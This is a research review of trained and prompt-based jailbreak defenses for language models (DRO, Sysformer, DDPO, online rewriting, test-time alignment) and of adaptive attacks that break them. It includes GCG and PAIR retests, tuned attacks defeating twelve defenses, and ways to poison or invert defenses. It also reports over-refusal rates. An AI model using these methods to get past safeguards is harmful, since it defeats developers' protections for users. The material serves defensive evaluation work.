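### What a safety prompt changes inside a model

A safety prompt might work by helping the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making refusal more likely in a model that already distinguishes them. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, using eight open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

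They had GPT-3.5 write 100 pairs of questions, with each pair built on the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They ran each question without a safety prompt and with each of three hand-written ones. Each time, they recorded the last input token's hidden state at the top layer, which is the list of numbers the model uses to compute the first token of its answer.

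All three safety prompts shifted the hidden states of both harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, usually toward the region where refusals are more common. The two kinds of questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably separate them further. With Llama-2's official safety prompt, the share of harmful questions that Mistral-7B v0.1 answered fell from 65% to 20%, but the share of harmless questions that Llama-2 refused rose from 4% to 21%.

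This helps explain why hand-written safety prompts often cause over-refusal, but the evidence covers only clear cases. Zheng and colleagues removed every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused and checked the rest by hand, so the set contains few of the borderline requests that models most often get wrong. The analysis also didn't include jailbreaks, which may disguise a harmful request well enough that the model represents it internally as harmless.

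### DRO: moving requests along a refusal direction

Even if a written prompt pushes every request toward refusal, a trained one might push harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), from the same paper, trains such a prompt in three steps.

1. The program compresses each hidden state $x$ into four numbers, $g(x)=V^{\top}(x-a)$. The columns of $V$ are the four directions in which the recorded states vary most, and $a$ centers the data.
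2. It samples 20 answers to each question, measures how many are refusals, and fits a logistic regression that predicts this share from the four numbers. The fitted weights $w_r$ give the refusal direction.
3. It starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent.

The main loss depends on how far the soft prompt moves a request along the refusal direction, compared with the written prompt:

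$$s=w_r^{\top}\big(g(x_\theta)-g(x_0)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_r=-l\log\sigma(s)-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

$x_0$ is the hidden state with the written prompt, $x_\theta$ is the hidden state with the soft prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The label $l$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. At the start of training, $s$ is 0, so the loss is about 0.69 for every request. If training raises $s$ to 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful request but rises to 2.13 for a harmless one.

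The full loss has two more terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_r+\mathcal L_h+0.001\,\mathcal L_U.$$

$\mathcal L_h$ has the same form as $\mathcal L_r$ but uses the direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing $\mathcal L_h$ made little difference. $\mathcal L_U$ penalizes changes to everything in the hidden state outside the four numbers. Without it, answer quality dropped, with the average AlpacaEval win rate falling from 63.5 to 52.6.

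Starting from Llama-2's official safety prompt, DRO reduced the average share of AdvBench requests that the eight models answered from 10.3% to 1.4%. Refusals of separate harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, and the win rate hardly changed. A soft prompt trained on the same 200 questions to reproduce sample answers did worse, with 6.8% of harmful requests answered and a win rate of 56.3. DRO's improvement therefore came partly from its loss function, not just from using vectors.

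Individual models differed widely from the average. Mistral-7B v0.1 went from answering 62% of the harmful requests to 6%, which accounts for nearly four fifths of the total improvement. Llama-2 already refused all of them with the written prompt, so its gain was in refusing fewer harmless questions, down from 19% to 5%.

DRO also reduced the average ASR of GCG attack strings from 13.3% to 3.1%. Zheng and colleagues optimized these static strings on Llama-2 and reused them on the other seven models, so the test was weak for most of the models.

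### Sysformer: a new system prompt for each message

A fixed soft prompt must work for both a question about fireworks and a request for a bomb recipe. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small network to rewrite the system prompt's vectors based on the user's message.

The network takes in the embeddings of the system prompt and the user's message. In each of two rounds, it first updates the system prompt's vectors using one another, then updates them using the user's message. It outputs the same number of vectors as it received for the system prompt. The main model, whose weights stay frozen, receives these vectors followed by the unchanged user message.

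The training loss rewards a fixed refusal to harmful requests and an ordinary answer to harmless ones. It also includes a term that trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of request using the main model's final hidden state. An optional term keeps the new vectors close to the original system prompt to preserve the developer's instructions.

Sharma and colleagues trained a separate network for each model and benchmark. The table shows results with a standard safety prompt and then with Sysformer.

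| Model | Harmful requests refused, JailbreakBench | Harmful requests refused, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests not refused, JailbreakBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | 33% → 93% | 32% → 76% | 93% → 83% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 90% | 99% → 81% | 30% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 70% → 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% → 90% | 21% → 59% | 97% → 80% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 83% → 100% | 94% → 100% | 87% → 90% |

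Sysformer mainly increased refusals of harmful requests on models that rarely refused, and mainly reduced over-refusal on the two Llama models. Only Mistral improved or held steady on every measure. Sharma and colleagues write that the refusal rate for harmless requests stayed constant on Zephyr and Phi, but it rose from 7% to 17% on Zephyr and from 3% to 20% on Phi. The JailbreakBench test set has only 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, so these increases are three and five extra refusals.

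Training data also affected the balance. When the network was trained on JailbreakBench, Llama-2 refused 98% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests and 23% of harmless requests, compared with 81% and 3% when the network was trained on StrongREJECT itself. Part of the apparent generalization from JailbreakBench is therefore a greater tendency to refuse requests in general.

A fixed soft prompt trained with the same losses did much worse, refusing only 40% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests on Zephyr and 17% on Phi. This supports adapting the prompt to each message. However, the fixed prompt gave exactly the same refusal rates as the written one on Llama-3.1, which suggests that training barely changed it. DRO achieved much larger gains with a fixed soft prompt, though on other models.

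When trained only on plain requests, Sysformer refused about as few jailbreaks as the baselines. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six attack types to the training data. They report that the new version refused almost all jailbreaks on every model except Phi. But in a broader test with 28 attack types, 22 of them absent from training, it refused an average of 73% on Mistral, 67% on Llama-2, 53% on Phi and 48% on Zephyr.

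They also compared Sysformer with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small additions to its weights. Sysformer had the larger gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in five of ten comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. That is a good result for a method that leaves the model unchanged.

### Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization: one vector in a middle layer

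Sysformer's small network receives only the raw embeddings of the user's message, so it has to assess the message without using the main model's processing of it. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDPO, a method in which the main model partly processes the message first.

1. Before training, the program runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and finds the layer $N$ at which their last-token hidden states are least alike. In the five models tested, it lay between 62% and 81% of the way through, or roughly layers 20 to 26 in a 32-layer model.
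2. When a message arrives, the model processes it through layer $N$, with an empty placeholder that the other tokens ignore.
3. A two-layer network takes the hidden state of the message's last token, $h_N$, and computes one defensive vector, $e=f(h_N)$.
4. The program puts $e$ in the placeholder's position, and the remaining layers process it with the rest of the message. It reuses the same vector for every token of the answer.

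Training changes only the small network. It rewards a fixed refusal to harmful prompts and a helpful answer to benign ones. The training data included 50 examples of GCG and hand-written jailbreaks.

Obidov and colleagues compared DDPO with RPO, PAT and DRO on nine kinds of harmful prompt, seven of which were absent from training. In each cell below, the first figure is the average ASR, and the second is the share of 500 harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered. One such request asked for help with an apology to a professor after the user "bombed" a test.

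| Model | No defense | PAT | RPO | DRO | DDPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8 / 94.5 | 5.7 / 75.8 | 2.6 / 70.6 | 1.6 / 92.4 | 0.8 / 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5 / 91.5 | 62.1 / 86.8 | 58.0 / 97.6 | 40.1 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 94.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4 / 90.9 | 21.3 / 79.0 | 3.0 / 11.8 | 16.2 / 85.4 | 0.7 / 95.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6 / 69.4 | 8.7 / 68.4 | 3.5 / 70.0 | 6.1 / 76.2 | 1.4 / 93.2 |
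| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2 / 96.5 | 69.3 / 96.2 | 71.4 / 89.2 | 62.9 / 98.0 | 1.0 / 95.6 |

DDPO had the lowest ASR on all five models. The difference was largest on DeepSeek and OpenChat, where between 40% and 71% of attacks still succeeded against the fixed defenses. DDPO also worked on attacks it hadn't been trained on. For example, PAIR's ASR on OpenChat fell from 97.1% to 4.4%. With RPO's suffix, Vicuna answered only 11.8% of the borderline requests, which shows over-refusal that the original tests of RPO didn't measure.

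The size of the lead is less certain, because the older methods did much worse in this comparison than in their developers' own tests. Mo and colleagues found that PAT reduced PAIR's ASR to 1% on Vicuna-7B, but here the ASR was still 46.5% on Vicuna-13B. PAT also lowered Vicuna's MMLU score from 54.7 to 40.6 in this comparison, though Mo and colleagues saw little change on open models. The older defenses may not carry over to new tests, or this comparison may not have reproduced them well. DRO's original training set also contained no jailbreaks, while DDPO's did.

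A comparison within DDPO is more convincing because it changes only one thing. Obidov and colleagues trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer. The ASR was 47.2% on Vicuna and 79.3% on OpenChat, higher than with no defense. The fixed vector had to encourage both answers to benign prompts and refusals to harmful ones, and on these models the first effect seems to have been stronger. Using five or ten vectors gave no consistent improvement over one.

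DDPO's network takes the hidden state from the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most and uses it to select a vector, so it probably works much like a classifier that turns on refusal. That would explain the low ASR and the good performance on borderline requests. If so, an attacker could bypass the defense by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one at that layer.

### Updating the defense during an attack

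Many jailbreak programs reword a refused request and try again. DDPO would treat the hundredth variant the same as the first. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) instead updates the defense as these attempts come in.

Their system rewrites the text of the user's message instead of changing the system prompt. A small language model first learns to recover the plain harmful request from its jailbroken version. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewrites that lead the target model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well.

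The rewriting model continues to learn after release. If the target model's answer contains any of 208 refusal phrases, the program treats the message as harmful and trains the rewriting model to make the target model refuse such messages more reliably. It updates the rewriting model after every five messages, mixing in old harmful and harmless examples to preserve what it learned earlier.

An attacker who sends many near-copies of one request could pull these updates too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore keep a running average $v$ of past gradients and split each new gradient $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ that lies along $v$ and a part $g^{\perp}$ at right angles to it. The update uses

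$$g'=\lambda g^{\parallel}+g^{\perp},\qquad \lambda=0.01.$$

For example, if past updates all pointed along the first axis and the new gradient is $(3,4)$, the program uses $(0.03,4)$. This removes nearly all of the gradient's component along the direction of past updates and leaves the rest unchanged. Without this step, ASR on Llama 3 was 10.9 points higher.

The table shows results for PAIR, which had up to 20 attempts per request against the defended system. The first figure is the ASR according to the classifier Llama Guard. The second is the perplexity of reference answers to harmless questions, where lower is better.

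| Target model | No defense | DPP | Rewriting only | Rewriting with updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% / 6.8 | 61% / 7.3 | 43% / 5.7 | 30% / 5.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% / 7.2 | 80% / 8.0 | 58% / 6.1 | 32% / 6.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% / 7.4 | 81% / 8.1 | 61% / 6.8 | 31% / 7.0 |

Updating the defense clearly helped, and the rewriting model hadn't been trained on PAIR. But the attack success rate is still high, at 23% to 38% across all five attack methods and three target models.

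Rewriting improved the measured quality of answers for harmless users, probably because clearer questions are easier to answer. Online updates then slightly reduced that improvement, by about 0.2 points of perplexity on each model. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the method improves answers to harmless requests as well as security, but they don't report how often the model refuses such requests. A small number of new refusals might not be noticeable in the average perplexity.

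That omission matters because the program treats every refused message as harmful. If the model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about a lethal dose, the next update trains the rewriting model to make such refusals more likely. The old harmless examples in each update limit this effect, but they may not include similar questions. The program also learns nothing from a successful jailbreak, because the answer contains no refusal.

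### Test-Time Safety Alignment

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) optimizes the embedding vectors of the user's message separately for each request, without any training. The program generates an answer, and OpenAI's moderation service scores its harmfulness from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.1 or more, the program adds small random changes to the vectors, generates and scores new answers, and uses the scores to estimate which direction reduces harm. It then moves the vectors in that direction, keeping them close to the originals, and repeats the process up to ten times.

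On 2,000 harmful jailbreaks, the number of answers from Llama-3.1-8B that the service flagged fell from 218 to 0. Four of the five models reached zero, while Gemma 3 1B fell only from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's safety training is too limited, or its embeddings too small, for the search to find a safe answer nearby.

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the same moderation service guided the search and graded the result. The service also received only the first 128 tokens of each answer. On 210 harmless prompts with suspicious framing, the scores didn't rise. But moderation scores can't show whether the answers remained useful, because refusals usually score low too.

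### Access, delay and readability

| Method | Access to the target model | Extra work per request | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Gradients in training, input vectors in use | Almost none | Nearly the original safety prompt |
| Sysformer | Gradients in training, input vectors in use | One pass through a small network | No reliable text |
| DDPO | Gradients in training, a middle layer in use | One pass through a two-layer network | Nothing |
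| Online learning | Text answers only | A rewrite, plus an update every five messages | Each rewritten message |
| Test-Time Safety Alignment | Input vectors | 8 to 29 seconds on average when the search runs | The user's original words |

Only the online learning defense works on a closed model through an ordinary API, because these APIs accept text, not vectors. The other four require open weights or the cooperation of the company that runs the model. Training also takes a lot of memory, because gradients have to pass through the whole target model. Sharma and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters for this reason, so the results are weak evidence of how these methods would perform on today's largest models.

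Delay is a serious problem only for Test-Time Safety Alignment. The service must score a complete answer before responding, even to a harmless request, so the user can't watch the answer appear word by word. For Sysformer, Sharma and colleagues report an overhead of 22 to 27 seconds on JailbreakBench. This probably covers the whole test run, since a fixed soft prompt, which needs almost no extra computation, took about as long. Kaneko and colleagues found that online updates added a few milliseconds on average, but their baseline already included the rewriting model, so this excludes the rewriting time.

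Soft prompts are harder to review than gibberish suffixes, which at least look strange. When Zheng and colleagues replaced each of DRO's trained vectors with the nearest token in the vocabulary, 18 of 24 soft prompts decoded to exactly their starting text, and the other six differed slightly. The changes that altered the model's behavior were too small to show up as different words. Saglam and Kalogerias found the same with the user's message, which decoded to its original words every time.

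A malicious soft prompt could be just as hard to spot. Zheng and colleagues warn that anyone who swaps the labels in DRO's loss can train a prompt that makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and such a prompt might still decode to an ordinary safety instruction. Saglam and Kalogerias tried to reverse their method and failed to produce seriously harmful answers. This is only mildly reassuring, because their search estimates a direction from a few noisy scores, while DRO uses exact gradients.

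### What the user can now influence

An attacker can try to override a fixed system prompt but can't change it. Adapting the prompt to each message removes that protection. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that user text can influence the system prompt in Sysformer, but they expect this to be hard to exploit because Sysformer works with shallow features of the embeddings and doesn't reason about meaning. This is plausible for attackers who write jailbreaks by hand. An attacker with the weights, however, could run a gradient search through both Sysformer and the main model for a message that weakens the system prompt while asking for harmful help.

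The influence could also extend to rules unrelated to safety. A company's system prompt may forbid the model from revealing a discount code or quoting another customer's order, and Sysformer rewrites the vectors for those rules too. The optional loss term keeps the vectors numerically close to the originals, but DRO's results show that tiny changes can alter behavior. Sharma and colleagues tested a generic safety prompt that contains no such rules.

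DDPO does not change the system prompt, but the user's message still determines the defensive vector. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, yet they report no attack optimized to make the small network choose the wrong vector.

In the online learning defense, one user's messages can change how the system treats everyone else's. Someone could repeatedly send harmless questions that the model tends to refuse, such as questions about medicine doses, and train the shared rewriting model to block similar questions from other people. Kaneko and colleagues tested attackers who wanted harmful answers, not ones who wanted to make the service less useful. Giving each account its own copy of the rewriting model would prevent one user from affecting others, but an attacker could then avoid what the defense had learned about them by opening a new account.

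## Testing the defense against attackers who adapt to it

Developers have to choose a defense before attackers encounter it, whether it consists of readable words, gibberish or trained vectors. Attackers can then send messages, read the responses and look for a way around the defense. The ASR measured in a test depends heavily on how much the test lets attackers adapt in this way.

### Stored, rerun and tuned attacks

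The easiest test replays stored, or static, attacks, which produced most of the low figures published for RPO, PAT and DPP.

A harder test reruns a generic attack program, such as GCG or PAIR, with the defense in place. The program revises its messages based on how the defended model reacts. Papers usually call this an adaptive attack, although only the messages adapt. The program itself is still the one its developers wrote for undefended models, often run with its default budget.

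In the hardest test, people study the defense, choose or modify an attack to suit it, and spend a lot of time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that only this kind of test can support a claim of robustness, and they don't count a generic attack program with a small budget as adaptive.

A few modifications to an attack can completely change a defense's test results. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defenses that work on a model's internal representations, gives the example of Circuit Breakers, a defense that retrains the model. Its developers had tested it with an attack on the model's input vectors. Other researchers made three changes to the same attack and reached an attack success rate of 100% on both released models.

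### The developers' own adaptive tests

The RPO, PAT and DPP papers all report results for generic attacks rerun on the defended models. The table shows the two attacks most common across these tests. Each cell gives the ASR when the attacker had no access to the defense, then the ASR when the attack ran against it.

| Defense | Target model | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RPO | Vicuna-13B | 16% → 20% | 0% → 1% |
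| RPO | Llama-2-7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| PAT | Vicuna-7B | 1% → 21% | 1% → 23% |
| PAT | Llama-2-7B | 1% → 15% | 0% → 12% |
| DPP | Llama-2-7B | not tested | 4% → 12% |
| DPP | Mistral-7B | 4% → 84% | 2% → 39% |

RPO seems to hold up best. Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the suffix and report that 500 steps of GCG did not break the defense. PAIR sometimes obtained answers that sounded cooperative but were harmless or irrelevant.

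Their test was easy, though. It used PAIR and GCG, two of the three attacks that RPO had optimized its suffix against, so it didn't show how the suffix handles unfamiliar attacks. On Llama-2, the two attacks succeeded only 4% and 2% of the time without any defense, which left little for a defense to prevent. The paper's threat model also lets the attacker switch between jailbreaks until one works, but the paper reports results for each attack separately. On Vicuna, an attacker could have skipped the optimization and used the hand-written role-play, which still succeeded 70% of the time against the suffix.

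In the same test, Zhou and colleagues tuned an attack to one of the baselines, a filter that blocks improbable text. They used a version of GCG that also makes its strings more probable, and the ASR on Vicuna rose from 1% to 14%. They had no tailored attack for two other baselines, SmoothLLM and rephrasing, and reused the generic attacks, so those figures didn't change.

PAT weakened much more under adaptive attack. Mo and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both the model's parameters and the defense. Averaged over four attacks, ASR rose from 2.3% to 24.8% on Vicuna and from 1.0% to 12.3% on Llama-2. Without a defense, the averages were 74.5% and 40.8%, so the prefix still stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. About a quarter of the attacks on Vicuna succeeded, however, so Mo and colleagues are generous in calling this "reliable robustness".

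DPP held up better on Llama-2 than on Mistral when attackers adapted to it. On Llama-2, the average success rate over the three attacks that appear in both of the paper's tests rose from 4.7% to 13.0%. On Mistral, the average over five attacks rose from 2.4% to 50.7%, and PAIR and TAP each reached 84%. Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization did even worse on Mistral, where PAIR and TAP succeeded every time, so DPP was still the best of the prompts Xiong and colleagues compared. A developer who had seen only the static results would have expected Mistral with DPP to be slightly safer than Llama-2 with DPP.

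### Static results can pick the wrong prompt

DPP's three suffixes for Llama-2, which came from different seeds, suggest that static and adaptive ASRs can differ in how they rank defenses as well as in size. If so, a developer can't rely on the static test to choose between prompts, even though it takes less compute.

| Suffix | Average ASR, static attacks | Average ASR, rerun attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
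| DPP 1 | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| DPP 2 | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| DPP 3 | 2.5% | 23.9% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.3% | 24.1% |

The suffix with the lowest static ASR had the highest ASR of the three when Xiong and colleagues reran the attacks. (The two columns don't cover exactly the same attacks. The second includes one that varies the model's decoding settings, which users of a hosted model often can't do.)

The third suffix is worded almost exactly like Self-Reminder, and its advantage shrinks to 0.2 points when the attacks are rerun. Its lower static ASR is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that evolving the wording helps.

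The defense's position also matters more under adaptive attack. When Xiong and colleagues reran GCG, it succeeded 57% of the time against DPP prefixes and 15% against suffixes, compared with 13% and 6% for static attack strings. Prefixes may be easier to override because the attacker's text comes after them.

### A second look at RPO

Xiong and colleagues also reran attacks on Llama-2 with RPO's released suffix. GCG succeeded 92% of the time, although RPO's developers had measured 0% with the same attack and model. The average success rate over four attacks was 52.6%, the highest among the defenses compared.

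Part of the gap arises because the attack was stronger in the retest. GCG's ASR on undefended Llama-2 was 2% in the original test and 55% in the retest, although the requests and scoring also differed. The scoring may explain another part. The original test used a judge model, while the retest checked for refusal phrases and presumably counted every answer without one as a success. That would include the cooperative but harmless answers that Zhou and colleagues noticed, so 92% is probably too high.

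Some of the other attacks in the retest were too weak. Stored AutoDAN messages succeeded 28% of the time against RPO's suffix, but rerunning AutoDAN on the defended model succeeded only 17% of the time. An attacker with access to the defended model can also send the stored messages, so the lower figure reflects a poor attack rather than a stronger defense. Developers can quickly check any adaptive test by comparing its success rate with that of stored messages.

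### Twelve defenses under tuned attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a much harder test. They took 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero, and chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each one. They wanted to learn whether a defense could be broken, rather than how much computing power that would take, so they assumed an attacker who has plenty of it and knows how the defense is built.

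The attacks came from gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with a language model, and people. The three automated methods follow the same cycle as a prompt optimizer, and the evolutionary search draws on one, GEPA.

| Type of defense | Defenses | Result under tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% |
| Optimized prompt text | RPO | ASR of 96% and 98% |
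| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case bypassed, and 95% |

The rates aren't comparable between rows, because each defense was tested on roughly the benchmark its developers had used. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks from HarmBench, and the others against prompt injections, most of them in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where the model uses tools such as email and a calendar.

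RPO is the only optimized prompt among the 12 defenses. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning obtained harmful answers for 98% of the requests, and GCG, a gradient attack, did so for 96%. RPO's originally reported average ASRs on the same benchmark ranged from 3.2% to 29.6%, depending on the model. Two independent groups have now used GCG, which supposedly couldn't break RPO's suffix, to reach ASRs above 90%, so the original adaptive test almost certainly underestimated the attack.

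The 98% needs qualifying because both attackers had advantages over an ordinary user of a closed model. The attacking model had no safety training and had been given the methodology section of the RPO paper. Its score used the target's token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide, and the gradient attack needed the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues also don't name the target model for this test or give the ASR of the same attacks without the suffix, so the result doesn't show whether RPO hindered the attackers. They saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompting defenses and those that worked without them.

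For the two hand-written prompting defenses, the paper does report how often attacks succeeded without them. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, evolutionary search succeeded in 100% of cases with no defense, 99% with Spotlighting and 95% with Prompt Sandwiching. On GPT-5 Mini, the corresponding rates were 75%, 47% and 69%.

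Nasr and colleagues conclude that these prompts add no robustness, but a drop from 75% to 47% is hard to dismiss. It may partly reflect chance, since they ran only one search per case and say that results vary a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini. Still, a prompt may add some robustness when the underlying model is already fairly robust.

People did better than the programs. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat every challenge, including the ones on GPT-5 Mini. In the 29 cases that both groups attempted, evolutionary search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded in each. That comparison favors the participants, because it compares the pooled results of hundreds of people with a single run of the program. Three participants tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and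 the other two did worse than the program.

Defenses that report near-zero ASRs on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks, which is the paper's most useful lesson for prompt optimization. Testing with automated attacks is necessary, but it can't prove that a defense works, because another attack might still break it. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers not to treat the paper's attacks as a target. A suffix optimized to stop only them would repeat RPO's mistake with a better set of attacks.

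### Judge errors under attack

An attack program can exploit a judge model's mistakes just as a prompt optimizer can. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and the attacker gets 100 tries per request. If the errors are independent, the judge will record at least one false success for about 63% of the requests, even if the defense holds every time.

Nasr and colleagues saw a version of this when they tested StruQ. The attacking model found that it could raise its score by exploiting the target's tendency to copy repeated text, which did not measure the defense's strength. Their score for RPO included the verdict of HarmBench's classifier, so fooling that classifier could also raise the attacker's score. They checked every successful attack by hand to rule this out, which makes the 98% success rate more trustworthy than an automatic count.

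A judge can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. The successful attack then goes uncounted, and an attack program that relies on this judge will abandon a promising approach. A majority vote among several judges is one proposed remedy, but *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) finds no scoring strategy that clearly matches human judgment best. For an adaptive test, a person should read the answers counted as successes and a sample of the near misses.

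### Why optimized prompts fail against new attacks

RPO and PAT include an attacker in the search precisely to avoid this outcome. The difficulty is that the search can cover only a small set of attacks $A_0$ out of all the attacks $A$ that someone might send. If $s(a,d)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $d$, then

$$\max_{a\in A_0} s(a,d)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} s(a,d).$$

The optimizer searches for prompts that lower the left-hand side, but these prompts need not lower the right-hand side. If the search finds wording that happens to stop the attacks in $A_0$, the gap between the two sides grows.

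The attackers inside the searches were also weak. PAT's attack string could change by one token in each of 100 rounds, whereas a standard GCG attack takes 500 steps. RPO developed each new jailbreak only until it broke the current suffix or a fixed budget ran out. DPP's search had no attacker that responded to the suffix.

Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training has worked better for image classifiers, but only when the developers optimized the attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack they had included. Image researchers usually limit the attacker to tiny pixel changes, which gradient methods can search well. The threat model of Zhou and colleagues lets the attacker write anything that fits into the model's input, and three families of jailbreak are a tiny sample of that.

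The harmful requests were also few, only 25 each for RPO and PAT. In most machine learning, an overfitted system still does reasonably well on examples similar to those it was trained on. Nasr and colleagues note that a defense can't rely on this, because an attacker deliberately looks for cases the examples left out.

An attacker can also learn something about a fixed prompt from each failed message, while the prompt stays the same. The online learning defense by Kaneko and colleagues does update during an attack, but PAIR still succeeded against it about 30% of the time.

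### Repeated tries

If each try works with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } n \text{ tries})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=2\%$, going from 100 tries to 200 raises the attacker's chance of success from 87% to $1-0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 tries, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per try to below about 1 in 3,900.

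In the competition by Nasr and colleagues, Prompt Sandwiching failed to fully protect GPT-5 Mini even though only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model's reasoning setting. At 0.2%, a thousand independent tries would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

In practice, however, repeated attempts aren't independent. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, up to 80 times each and counted how many got a harmful answer at least once.

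| Tries per request | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% | 9% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate grew from 5% after five tries to 9% after 80. It would have grown to 56% if every request had the same chance on every try. A few requests got through easily and most hardly ever did, so repeating the same words achieved little. On Vicuna, repetition alone was almost enough to get requests through.

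With 36 tries per request, the strongest of the attacks that disguise the request in a template succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, ten times the rate for plain repetition. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger from someone who keeps pasting the same message, but it can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure, because that attacker's chance of success rises with each try.

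### Does the defense have to survive being known?

Mo and colleagues base their grey-box assumption on what a company can control. It can add a prefix on its own servers, where users can't see it, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker without the model's parameters and the prefix can't compute gradients for the two together.

A company that generates its own prefix and keeps it private will be harder to attack than one that copies a suffix from a public repository. PAT's average attack success rate on Vicuna was about ten times as high when the attacker had full access.

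Security researchers usually follow Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues adopt this standard. A secret can leak without the developer noticing, and every attacker can then use it.

An attacker often doesn't need to know the defense. In the rerun PAIR attack on DPP, the attacking model saw only its own messages, the target's answers and a score. It never saw the suffix, according to the algorithm printed by Xiong and colleagues. PAIR's attack success rate on Mistral still rose from 4% to 84%, so keeping the suffix secret would not have prevented this. The attack worked because it could query the defended model, which every user of a public chatbot can do.

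Nasr and colleagues measured more directly how much secrecy helps, using MELON, a defense against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. On Llama-3.3-70B, evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% with full information. Participants in the competition beat every defense without being told which ones they might face.

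Keeping the system prompt secret is worthwhile as an extra obstacle, but it doesn't justify skipping the adaptive test. A developer who wants to rely on a hidden prompt should at least test it against an attacker who can send many messages to the defended model and read the answers.

### What an optimized prompt can still do

Many people who misuse chatbots paste a jailbreak from a website, try a few variations and give up, without ever running an attack program. A static test roughly measures how well a defense holds up against them, and optimized prompts do well on it. When Mo and colleagues tested five kinds of hand-written jailbreak, PAT's prefix cut the average attack success rate from 18.8% to 1.4% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.8% to 0.8% on GPT-4.

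Self-Reminder achieved most of this without optimization, averaging 4.8% and 2.2%. A developer concerned only with casual misuse should compare an optimized prompt with a few well-chosen sentences before running a search.

Newer models also leave fewer attacks for a system prompt to prevent. Luo and Han tested three well-known jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. These worked on at least 95% of requests to Vicuna but only 0% or 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. That is lower than the rate for plain requests, probably because companies have trained their models to recognize these jailbreaks. Templates that disguise the request, for example as a coding task, still worked on up to 98% of requests to GPT-4o, and people can copy them just as easily. A stored set of attacks is useful only if the developer keeps adding the jailbreaks people currently share.

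A prompt can also make an attack take longer. On GPT-5 Mini, the median number of queries before the first successful injection was 58 with no defense and 73.5 with Spotlighting, but 38 with Prompt Sandwiching. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither prompt changed the median by more than one query. Slowing an attack helps mainly if the service detects the repeated failures and steps in.

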